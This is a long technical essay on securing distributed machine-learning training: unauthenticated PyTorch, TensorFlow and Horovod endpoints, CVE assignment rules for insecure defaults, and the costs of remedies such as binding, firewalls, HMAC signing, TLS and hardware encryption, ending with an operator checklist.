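PyTorch's RPC layer is designed to let one process run functions in another, and TensorFlow's server is designed to run graphs. A report that these endpoints run code therefore describes intended behavior. Removing that ability would break the programs that depend on it.

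Checks between the members of a job would also add limited protection. In the sixteen-worker job, every worker holds the whole model and normally reads from the same training data. If worker 3 could not run code on worker 7, an attacker who controlled worker 3 would be kept away from worker 7's credentials but would already have most of what they wanted. This is a good reply to the scenario behind CVE-2024-5480, in which the attacker had already taken over a worker.

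The operator is also better placed to draw the boundary, because PyTorch can't determine which machines belong to a job's owner and which belong to a rival team. A private network protects traffic that NCCL's encryption doesn't cover, such as RDMA, and any other unprotected services on the same machines. An operator who needs that network anyway can use it to protect the training ports with little extra work.

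Writing the limit down is accepted practice. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), addressed to people who publish models, recommends using a security policy to define what a project considers a vulnerability. Researchers then know which reports are welcome, and maintainers can focus on defects they intend to fix.

Finally, a CVE record without a patch can burden users. The user in *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan* upgraded PyTorch to clear an alert that no upgrade could clear. Users who see many such alerts may start to ignore critical ones they could act on.

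### Where the rule falls short

These arguments justify running code for a peer, but not without checking that the sender is one. SSH also runs commands sent by remote users, but it authenticates the users first. The point about legitimate members doesn't apply to outsiders, who start with neither the model nor the data.

A written "trusted network only" rule works only if operators read it. The Black Duck user seems to have learned of PyTorch's policy by asking about the alert, so an unfixable vulnerability record can be useful as well as burdensome. Ray's developer had a similar rule, but the ShadowRay attackers still found many Ray clusters on the open internet.

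The limit was also missing from the security policy of some versions to which people now apply it. Debian calls CVE-2024-48063 a non-issue because PyTorch's documentation says its distributed features are for internal communication only. But Debian lists version 1.13.1 as affected, and the security policy in that package only explains how to report a bug and doesn't mention distributed features. PyTorch may have warned users elsewhere.

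#### A private network and a public port

Operators could follow the rule more easily if the software listened only on the network they chose. TCPStore listens on every interface, which vLLM describes as "known and intentional" on the part of PyTorch's team. The operator then has to use a firewall to block connections that PyTorch could have prevented by listening only on the chosen network.

Restricting a training port to trusted servers is easy to get wrong. As printed, an example script in Ascend's guide would block the job's own second server. The job runs on two servers, 192.168.1.1 and 192.168.1.2, which communicate through the interface eth0. The script accepts connections from the second server on a different interface, eno1, and then drops everything that arrives for the training port on eth0.

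Correcting the interface name would still leave gaps in the filtering. The script covers only one port and uses iptables, which filters only IPv4. Ascend's list of PyTorch's listening ports includes 29500 and 29400 but not the port that the operating system picks for the workers' store under the c10d rendezvous. For Huawei's own communication library, HCCL, the guide gives a fixed range of 16 ports, which is much easier to put in a firewall rule.

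#### Users who can't isolate themselves

The "trusted network only" rule works best when one group owns the network and trusts everyone on it. TensorFlow acknowledges that this is often not the case. It recommends isolating the network partly because a malicious tenant could otherwise send graphs that run under another tenant's identity.

TensorFlow leaves network isolation to "the users", who may have no means of providing it. On a university cluster, a student can start a training job but usually can't change the firewall or divide the network. The administrator can, but may not know which framework the student is running or which ports it will open. Both may miss a warning in PyTorch's repository.

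### How far performance explains the missing checks

PyTorch and TensorFlow give no measurements to support the performance reason. It is more convincing for encryption than for authentication, because a job pays for them differently. Roughly,

total cost = C × a + B × e

where C is the number of connections, a the cost of authenticating one, B the number of bytes sent, and e the cost of encrypting and decrypting one byte. NVIDIA's optional TLS for NCCL has both costs: a handshake for each connection and encryption of everything sent over it.

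Suppose a handshake takes one millisecond. The sixteen-worker job has 120 pairs of Gloo workers, so authenticating them all would take 0.12 seconds, even one after another, in a run that may last three weeks. The start-up delay could be noticeable in a very large job. A single store that checked 98,304 ranks one at a time would need another 98 seconds, about as long as the whole connection phase took in Wu's test of the faster store server, though several threads could share that work. A job that restarts after a hardware failure would face the delay again.

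Encryption costs something for as long as data flows. For a model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient value, the gradient takes up 14 gigabytes. In a ring of 16 workers, each one sends

2 × (15/16) × 14 = 26.25 gigabytes

per training step, or about 2.6 million gigabytes over 100,000 steps. Even a small cost per byte could slow training here.

Gradients, however, can't carry code. The traffic that can lead to code execution is mostly small: store entries, function names and arguments in RPC calls, and occasional pickled objects. PyTorch already sends the tensors in an RPC call separately from the pickle. Encrypting only the small messages would add little overhead, and authenticating peers would keep outsiders from sending them. The performance argument is therefore strongest for the least dangerous traffic. Authentication alone would still leave gradients open to an on-path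 attacker.

Compatibility and the work of delivering keys to every process explain the current defaults better than performance does. TCPStore, for example, listens on every interface, even though listening on one would be no slower. Even NVIDIA now offers encryption but leaves key delivery to the application.

### The CVE Program's criteria

The vendors' policies alone do not settle what counts as a vulnerability, because the organizations that assign CVE numbers have to follow common rules. The current edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, through conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

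An open RPC endpoint clearly meets the first part. The second part is harder to apply. PyTorch's explicit policy is that anyone who can connect can run code, so an attacker who connects and runs code doesn't violate it. But most operators would assume that strangers may not run programs on their machines, and that expectation could count as an "implicit" policy.

The rules on defaults are more useful. The previous edition, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, recommended in a single sentence that insecure default settings be treated as vulnerabilities. In the discussion that led to the change, CVE Program participants objected that "insecure" is subjective and worried that records could seem to "nitpick" design choices made for functional reasons. They repeatedly cited the "element of surprise", meaning that a well-known, clearly documented default is less likely to be a vulnerability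 than one users don't expect.

Under the new rules, numbering authorities should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. They may, but need not, make an exception for defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". An early draft was more favourable to vendors and recommended not counting such defaults as vulnerabilities.

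"Trusted network only" is a fairly good answer for TensorFlow, which has documented its server's behaviour since at least 2019. It is a weaker answer for PyTorch's RPC. The default allows direct exploitation, the policy in version 1.13.1 lacked the warning, and GitHub's reviewers at first approved an advisory on the behaviour, which suggests that it wasn't widely known.

The choice of interfaces that TCPStore listens on is probably the behavior most likely to surprise users. PyTorch's policy warns that connections can come from anywhere, but a programmer who gives TCPStore a host can easily assume that the server will listen only on that address. vLLM's developers, who work closely with PyTorch, made that assumption.

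The CVE for that mistake went to vLLM, which fits the current rules. When another product's feature can be used securely, each product made vulnerable by using it insecurely gets its own CVE. vLLM could have used TCPStore securely by passing it a socket already bound to the right address. PyTorch RPC has no way to authenticate callers, so any CVE would belong to PyTorch itself, unless running it on an isolated network counts as secure use.

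The CVE Program tells numbering authorities to assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists, and to assign one when they can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort. It also recommends that they agree with a supplier who finds a vulnerability in its own product, but makes no such recommendation when a supplier denies one.

#### Rejected or disputed

If an authority decides that a published CVE record doesn't describe a vulnerability, it may reject the record. Scanners may then drop the warning, even for operators whose ports are exposed. The other option is to mark the record as disputed. The authority must then explain the dispute in the record, and members of the CVE Program must show that explanation wherever they display the record.

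OSV's entry for CVE-2024-48063 still shows a score of 9.8 next to a note that the vulnerability is disputed. An operator who reads the entry learns that the endpoint is dangerous and that its developers don't consider this a defect. Some users who never call RPC will get an unnecessary alert, but that seems a smaller harm than removing the warning for everyone.

The current rules also require an explanation when an authority rejects a published record. Huntr gave none for rejecting its two PyTorch records. The rules don't apply to old decisions, but they would apply to a new report about PyTorch RPC. On these criteria, a disputed record would be easier to defend than no record.

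### OpenTelemetry's change of default

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has changed a default like TCPStore's. Its Collector, a server that receives measurements and logs from other programs, used to listen on every network interface. According to OpenTelemetry's *Hardening the Collector Episode 1*, the developers began discussing this in 2022 because of CVE-2022-27664, a flaw that could make a server hang. The open default made the flaw easier to exploit, though it had not caused it. At first, in September of that year, they added a warning to the log but kept the default, mainly for compatibility.

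A year later, in *Why is the default host?*, yurishkuro (2023) complained that the Collector was warning users about its own default setting, and argued that the developers should change the default if it was unsafe and otherwise drop the warning. Another developer, mx-psi, replied that no single default would work everywhere, because the right address for a container depends on its network.

They also disagreed about how much weight to give a public catalogue of software weaknesses that includes listening on all interfaces. yurishkuro thought an entry proved little, since many programs listen this way without anyone objecting. mx-psi answered that the entry was at least some evidence, and that the Collector already turned on TLS by default. In an informal vote, most participants favoured localhost.

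The developers introduced the change gradually. In January 2024 they merged a switch that let users try it. In June, prompted by a security audit and another denial-of-service flaw, CVE-2024-36129, they made localhost the default for 17 components, with a temporary way to opt out. They published the new version on 1 July and warned in the release notes, OpenTelemetry's *v1.11.0/v0.104.0*, that it might break the Collector's main receiver in containers.

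The change did break things, despite almost two years of warnings. Within two days, marcalff (2024) had to repair the automated tests of OpenTelemetry's own C++ library. In *Jaeger v1.59 doesn't accept OpenTelemetry data on ports 4317/4318*, mpbnkg (2024) reported that Jaeger, a request-tracing tool that uses the Collector's code, was refusing connections from other containers. The fix was to set Jaeger to listen on every interface again, and Jaeger's maintainers restored that default in the next release. yurishkuro, the maintainer whose complaint had restarted the debate, announced the restored default.

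OpenTelemetry's change protected people who ran the Collector on one machine and never needed outside connections. Many container users went back to the open setting, though some now did so knowingly. The case also suggests that CVE records without a simple fix can be useful, because the developers cited two CVEs as reasons for improving the default even though neither record was mainly about it.

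A localhost default would be worse for distributed training, since it would break every job that runs on more than one machine. But PyTorch operators, unlike the Collector's, already supply an address for the machine that runs the store. PyTorch could listen on that address alone, which would keep a single-machine job off the network if its operator entered localhost. Some existing jobs would fail, because on many cloud machines the public address exists only in the provider's network, so a program can't listen on it. An operator who had entered such an address would need a way to restore the old behaviour, like the one OpenTelemetry provided.

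## What each proposed fix stops and what it costs

Having PyTorch listen on one address is the cheapest of several changes that developers and operators could make. The changes protect against different attackers:

| Remedy | Outsider | On-path attacker | Hostile member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening on one interface | Keeps out those on other networks | No protection | No protection |
| Firewall or network policy | Keeps out everyone the rule excludes | No protection | No protection |
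| Per-job secret for signing messages | Keeps them out | Prevents changes but not reading | No protection |
| Mutual TLS | Keeps them out | Prevents reading and changes | No protection |
| Function allowlist | Limits calls to the listed functions | Limits calls to the listed functions | Limits calls to the listed functions |
| Data-only format instead of pickle | Prevents code in messages, not false data | Prevents code in messages, not false data | Prevents code in messages, not false data |
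| Encryption in the network card or link | Keeps out machines without a key | Prevents reading and changes on that link | No protection |

### Why a hostile member passes every connection check

Suppose the sixteen workers use mutual TLS, each with its own certificate. An intruder who controls worker 3 sends worker 7 a malicious pickle in an object collective. Worker 3's certificate is genuine and nobody has altered the message in transit, so worker 7 accepts the message and unpickles it, which runs the intruder's code there.

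The other connection-level fixes also let worker 3 through, because it holds the job's secret, its machine has the keys for any encrypted link, and the firewall has to admit its address.

Separate certificates still help after an attack, because the operator can see which worker sent a message and revoke that worker's certificate. With one shared key, the operator has to replace it for the whole job.

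Limits on what a message may contain are most useful when the intruder has taken over only one machine. If the intruder got in through a malicious package in the container image, the package is probably already running in all sixteen workers.

### Binding and filtering

The framework or the application has to set which interface a port listens on. vLLM does this for some of its stores with a pre-bound socket, but PyTorch's default hasn't changed. Binding a port to a specific interface doesn't slow training.

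Binding a store to a private address doesn't keep out connections that a cloud provider forwards from the machine's public address.

Binding also depends on picking the right interface. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release Notes* (2026) list a fix in version 2.30.3 for an inverted condition that made NCCL select the wrong interface.

Operators or cluster administrators can set up firewalls and network policies today without changing the framework. These cover every TCP port, including those with no security options of their own. The main drawback is the work of updating the rules as jobs change. A firewall checks addresses, so any program on an allowed machine can connect, regardless of who started it.

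### Signing messages with a per-job secret

If all the workers hold a secret that nobody else has, they can use it to sign their messages. The usual method is HMAC, which combines the secret K and the message m with a hash function H, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint:

tag = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two strings. The sender attaches the tag to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the secret and discards the message if the two tags differ. An outsider can't produce a valid tag, and an on-path attacker who changes the message makes its tag invalid.

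The receiver has to check the tag before it unpickles the message, because unpickling can run an attacker's code. PyMOTW's *hmac*, part of a Python tutorial, recommends this order for data sent over a socket. Its sample program hard-codes the secret, which would be a mistake in a real training job because anyone with the code would have the secret.

An on-path attacker can also record a signed message and send it again later. To prevent this, the sender can sign a counter and the receiver's rank along with each message, and the receiver can reject any counter value it has already seen.

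#### Horovod's launcher

Horovod, a training framework that Uber released in 2017, was an early user of per-job secrets. Its version 0.19.2 source code (Horovod, 2019) generates a new secret each time the launcher starts a run. The launcher runs a small service on its own machine and another on each worker machine. These services exchange addresses and find the network interfaces that all the machines can use.

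*[源码解析] 深度学习分布式训练框架 horovod (4)*, a Chinese guide to a later version, reproduces the code of these services. Each message passes through an object called Wire, which Horovod creates with the secret. Wire appears to sign outgoing messages and check incoming ones.

The services need this protection because they listen on every interface, on a random port. An operator can name the interfaces Horovod should use, but in this code the setting only filters the addresses a service gives to its peers, and the service still listens on every interface. PyTorch's TCPStore has the same problem.

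Horovod carelessly puts the secret on the command line that it sends to each worker machine over ssh, encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. On a standard Linux machine, any local user can list other users' running commands, and so could copy the secret. Horovod also runs ssh without requiring the worker machine to match its known identity, so an on-path attacker who impersonates that machine could probably receive the secret too.

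The secret also does not protect the key-value server that Horovod 0.19.2 uses when a user asks it to run a Python function. The launcher pickles the function and puts it on the server, where the workers fetch it and leave their pickled results for the launcher to read. Horovod starts the server without giving it the secret, so an outsider who could reach it could replace the function to attack the workers, or plant a false result to attack the launcher.

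GitLab's *CVE-2026-31234* (2026), published on 12 May, describes this kind of attack on workers in versions up to 0.28.1. Anyone can write to the server, but the attack works only if the malicious value arrives before the legitimate one. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-31234*, gives a severity score of 9.8. OSV's *Horovod Vulnerable to Command Injection* covers a related flaw in the server for elastic jobs. That server unpickles a value as soon as a client sends it, so the attacker doesn't have to send one before the legitimate value arrives.

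Horovod sends gradients through MPI, Gloo or NCCL, which open their own connections, so the key does not protect them. Ray's Horovod settings describe the key as a "secret used for communication between workers", which readers could easily take to include gradients.

### How a scheduler can deliver a fresh secret

A scheduler already starts every process of a job, so it is in a good position to give each one the same secret:

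1. When the job starts, the scheduler draws 32 random bytes and writes them as hexadecimal text.
2. It saves this text in the cluster's secret store and gives only this job permission to read it.
3. It adds a reference to the secret to the description of each process or pod, leaving out the secret itself.
4. On each machine, the cluster software fetches the secret and places it in a file that only the job's user can read, preferably in memory.
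5. The process reads the file just before it opens its first connection and passes the secret to the communication library.
6. When the job ends, the scheduler deletes the secret.

Flyte, an open-source workflow scheduler for Kubernetes, automates the middle of this procedure. According to Flyte's *Using Secrets in a Task*, it labels each pod, including those in PyTorch jobs, with references to the secrets that the task requested. However, a task requests a secret by its name in the store, so the secret must already exist there. If a team uses the same secret for every job, a thief who steals it from an old job can join the next one.

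Instead of storing a secret for every job, a scheduler can compute each one from a master key:

K_job = HMAC(K_master, job number ‖ attempt number)

Someone who steals one job's secret can't use it to work out the master key or another job's secret. The master key must stay on the scheduler, because anyone who steals it can compute every job's secret.

#### Where the secret can leak

*Secret*, a page in Flyte's newer documentation, describes how users can receive a secret as an environment variable or a file. Environment variables are convenient, but every program a process starts normally inherits them. Some error reporters and experiment trackers also save all of a process's environment variables, so the secret may end up on another company's server.

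When a launcher prints its settings for debugging, any secrets in them can end up in the logs. NVFlare, NVIDIA's framework for federated learning, reduces this risk by keeping only a reference to the secret in the configuration. It replaces the reference with the secret in memory, as late as possible. Its developers warn programmers never to log the result or write it back to a configuration file.

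A secret stored on a shared disk can stay exposed after the job ends. Backups of a shared home directory may keep a file after the user deletes it. Training scripts often save their configuration next to the model, so a secret in that configuration goes to everyone who receives the model.

In Kubernetes, a user who can create pods in a namespace can normally attach that namespace's secrets to those pods. An intruder using a colleague's account could therefore start a pod and read the job's secret, even if the secret store is set up correctly.

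### Mutual TLS

Mutual TLS authenticates and encrypts messages, whereas signing leaves them readable. Gloo and NCCL can use TLS if the build includes it. The PyTorch and TensorFlow developers would first have to add a TLS option to TCPStore, PyTorch RPC and TensorFlow's server.

Certificates need more upkeep than a shared secret. If a certificate expires during a three-week run, existing connections would normally continue, but a worker that crashed would fail to reconnect.

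### Allowlists and data-only formats

With a function allowlist, the receiving process keeps a table of the functions that peers may call and rejects calls to any others. A parameter server might allow only get_parameters and apply_gradient. A hostile worker could not call eval, but it could still pass false gradients to apply_gradient. The allowlist also fails if it includes a function that is too general, such as one that loads any file the caller names.

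For PyTorch RPC, the framework's developers would have to build the list into the pickle reader, and users would have to register the functions in their existing scripts.

A data-only format such as JSON removes the instructions to call functions. JSON can describe numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and a JSON reader builds only those. Application developers can use it today without changing PyTorch. To broadcast a dictionary of settings, rank 0 can write it as JSON and send the bytes in ordinary broadcasts, much as PyTorch's object collectives do with pickle. Receivers should reject any announced length above a sensible limit so that a hostile worker can't exhaust their memory.

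This protects only the messages that the application itself sends, not the pickles that PyTorch's checkpointing code and c10d rendezvous exchange on their own.

Some messages are hard to convert to plain data because they contain code. XGBoost has a pickle-based helper for broadcasting Python objects, which training doesn't use but which helps users write their own metrics. The developers also note that PySpark, a system for distributing Python work, might pickle callback functions. Without pickle, users would have to install these functions on every machine beforehand, as with custom optimizers in MXNet.

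A safe format also doesn't help if the receiver runs the content afterwards, as TensorFlow's server does with graphs.

### Encrypting traffic that bypasses TCP sockets

NCCL's TLS doesn't cover RDMA or NVLink. For these, the hardware that moves the data has to encrypt it.

#### IPsec

IPsec encrypts IP packets between two machines. The operating system normally handles the encryption, so an administrator can protect all of a job's TCP ports without changing the framework. Because RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, the network card has to encrypt it. Some cards can do this for RDMA over Ethernet, which travels in IP packets. IPsec can't protect InfiniBand's own RDMA traffic because it doesn't travel in IP packets.

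As administrators usually set it up, IPsec identifies the machine that sent a packet, not the job. If two users' jobs share a machine, both can send traffic through that machine's encrypted connections. Each machine also needs one key per direction for every machine it communicates with. In a cluster of 1,000 machines, each machine can need 2 × 999 = 1,998 keys.

#### PSP

Google designed PSP, a protocol it published in 2022, for very large numbers of connections. The receiving card computes each connection's key from a master key on the card and a number in the packet, so it doesn't need to store a key for every incoming connection. Two jobs on the same machine can have different keys. PSP doesn't specify how the two ends agree on a key, so a training job would still need a secure channel for that.

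In May 2024, Linux developers discussed adding PSP to TCP connections. Kicinski (2024, *Re*) wrote that he expected virtual machines to share the card's key and the hypervisor, the software that runs them, to handle all their key operations. This would protect a cloud customer from attackers on the network, but the customer would still have to trust the provider.

Linux has since added PSP for TCP, but this doesn't cover RDMA. In the same discussion, Boris Pismenny of NVIDIA noted that the Ultra Ethernet group, which develops network standards for AI clusters, had mentioned using PSP for RDMA. Kicinski replied but didn't explain how that would work.

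#### NVLink on Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA offers NVLink encryption as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect a virtual machine and its GPUs from whoever runs the physical machine. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the multi-GPU mode of the older Hopper GPUs does not encrypt NVLink traffic, but Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to do so. A user later confirmed that the encryption worked on systems with eight B200 GPUs and the 590 driver.

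NVLink encryption protects against someone who taps the links between GPUs, which an outsider on the network can't do. It doesn't close any ports, so if a TCPStore in a confidential virtual machine is reachable, outsiders can still write to it, and a malicious pickle would run inside the protected area.

Confidential computing could help with key delivery. The hardware can produce a signed record of the software a machine loaded at launch. A key server could check this record and release the job's secret only to machines with approved software. A malicious package inside an approved image would still get the secret.

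### Measured costs

Encryption has a cost for each message as well as for each connection and each byte, so the earlier estimate needs another term:

total cost = C × a + M × m + B × e

where M is the number of messages and m the fixed cost of protecting one. The most useful recent measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at the company Confidential.ai and used one machine with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with confidential computing on and off, leaving the rest of the set-up unchanged.

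| Test | Off | On | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, 8 GPUs | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% more time |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers (FP8), 8 GPUs | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% more time |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, 8 GPUs | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% more time |
| NCCL all-reduce, 4 GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
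| NCCL all-to-all, 4 GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times the delay |

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss in both NCCL tests, but their bandwidth figures work out to losses of 16% and 13%. Either way, the claim in the forum reply that encryption wouldn't reduce performance on Blackwell was too optimistic.

The paper's summary reports a 10 to 13% performance loss for training with confidential computing, but this range excludes the FP8 run. The paper attributes that run's larger loss to its shorter training steps, in which communication takes up a larger share of the time. This explanation is doubtful because the FP8 run took longer than the 16-bit run even with confidential computing off.

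The 41-billion-parameter model was split so that all eight GPUs worked on each layer together, which requires an all-reduce in every layer. In the sixteen-worker example job, each GPU has a full copy of the model and exchanges only gradients, so NVLink encryption would probably slow it less.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for jobs like the example job, run on up to eight GPUs. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.68 times slower on average, and about 42 times slower for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

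These results come from encryption programs that Lee and colleagues wrote and ran on the GPUs, rather than from Blackwell's hardware, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the necessary drivers. They checked the programs against real confidential computing on a single H100, where the language models' training times matched to within about 1.3% on average. But a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with others, so that test couldn't show whether the overhead they measured for GPU-to-GPU encryption was realistic.

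Their explanation of the slowdown is still useful. In a ring of n GPUs, each all-reduce has 2(n − 1) steps, and each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another in every step. With k all-reduces per training step, this makes

4 × k × (n − 1)

operations per GPU. GPT-2-XL used 142 all-reduces, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations each.

PyTorch splits the gradient exchange into many all-reduces so that it can send some gradients while the GPU is still computing others. The bucket_cap_mb setting controls how much data goes into each one. By raising it to 400, Lee and colleagues reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The encryption overhead per transfer rose to 1.6 times its previous level, but the total overhead fell by about 90%. Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs was then about 3 times slower than without encryption. At 800, the number of transfers fell only to 8 while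 the overhead of each one rose sharply, so the total rose again.

Confidential computing can slow reinforcement learning further, because a job may also have to generate text. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on one GPU, it reduced the output of SGLang, a server similar to vLLM, by 34 to 39%. With patches that let the GPU keep working while data is copied, output fell by less than 1% in most tests, though these used a different model.

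#### Encryption between machines

Neither of these studies measured traffic between machines, but the speed of encryption gives a rough idea of what TLS or IPsec would cost. On Asad and Grunseid's machine, one processor core could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-256-GCM, a cipher that TLS and IPsec both support. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, each worker sends 26.25 gigabytes per training step. If a worker sends all of it to another machine, encryption takes at least

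26.25 / 13.9 ≈ 1.9 seconds

of one core's time, and decrypting what the worker receives takes about as long. The job slows down only if the processor has too few free cores or the GPUs have to wait.

A 400-gigabit network card can send 50 gigabytes per second, and encrypting that much data would occupy about four cores. A machine with eight such cards would need about 29 cores for sending and as many again for receiving. Encrypting on the card instead would free those cores. The actual number of cores needed would be higher than this estimate because the processor also has to copy the data and handle the packets.

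Confidential computing makes communication between machines harder still. According to Asad and Grunseid, it blocks direct transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so data must pass through the processor on both machines. They measured about 10 gigabytes per second between the processor and a GPU, and using more threads didn't help. At that rate, moving 26.25 gigabytes out of a GPU takes 2.6 seconds. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to allow direct transfers again, but their system did not yet support it.

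### What an operator can do without changing the framework

Operators should begin with the measures that cover every port and don't slow training:

1. Restrict incoming connections. Before the job starts, allow connections to its ports only from the job's own machines, over both IPv4 and IPv6. On InfiniBand, put the job in its own partition. Then try to connect from a machine outside the job, because a broken rule often produces no error.
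2. Reserve whole machines for the job. Other users' programs then can't reach its local ports or read secrets from its command lines.
3. Set addresses explicitly. vLLM advises operators to set VLLM_HOST_IP to a specific address instead of relying on the default, and NCCL accepts an exact interface name. During a trial run, list the open ports and check the address of each one, because some ports ignore these settings.
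4. Turn off what the job doesn't need, such as NCCL's RAS service. If the number of machines is fixed, the static rendezvous probably avoids the pickled list of participants that c10d keeps in its store, but new machines then can't join during the run.
5. Encrypt the traffic if other people can read the network. IPsec between the machines also protects ports that have no TLS option, such as TCPStore. Gloo's TLS is an alternative for Gloo's own connections, if the build includes it. Check whether the gradients use RDMA, which may bypass both.
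6. Limit what a compromised worker can take or destroy. Run the job as an ordinary user instead of root, with short-lived credentials that open only the job's own data. Make the training data read-only, block connections to the internet, and keep copies of saved models where the workers can't overwrite them. Of the measures in this list, these do the most against a hostile member.
7. Record connections. Protect AI recommends regular checks for unauthorized RPC calls. Individual calls are hard to judge from network traffic, but the operator knows which machines belong to the job and can set an alarm for connections from any other address.
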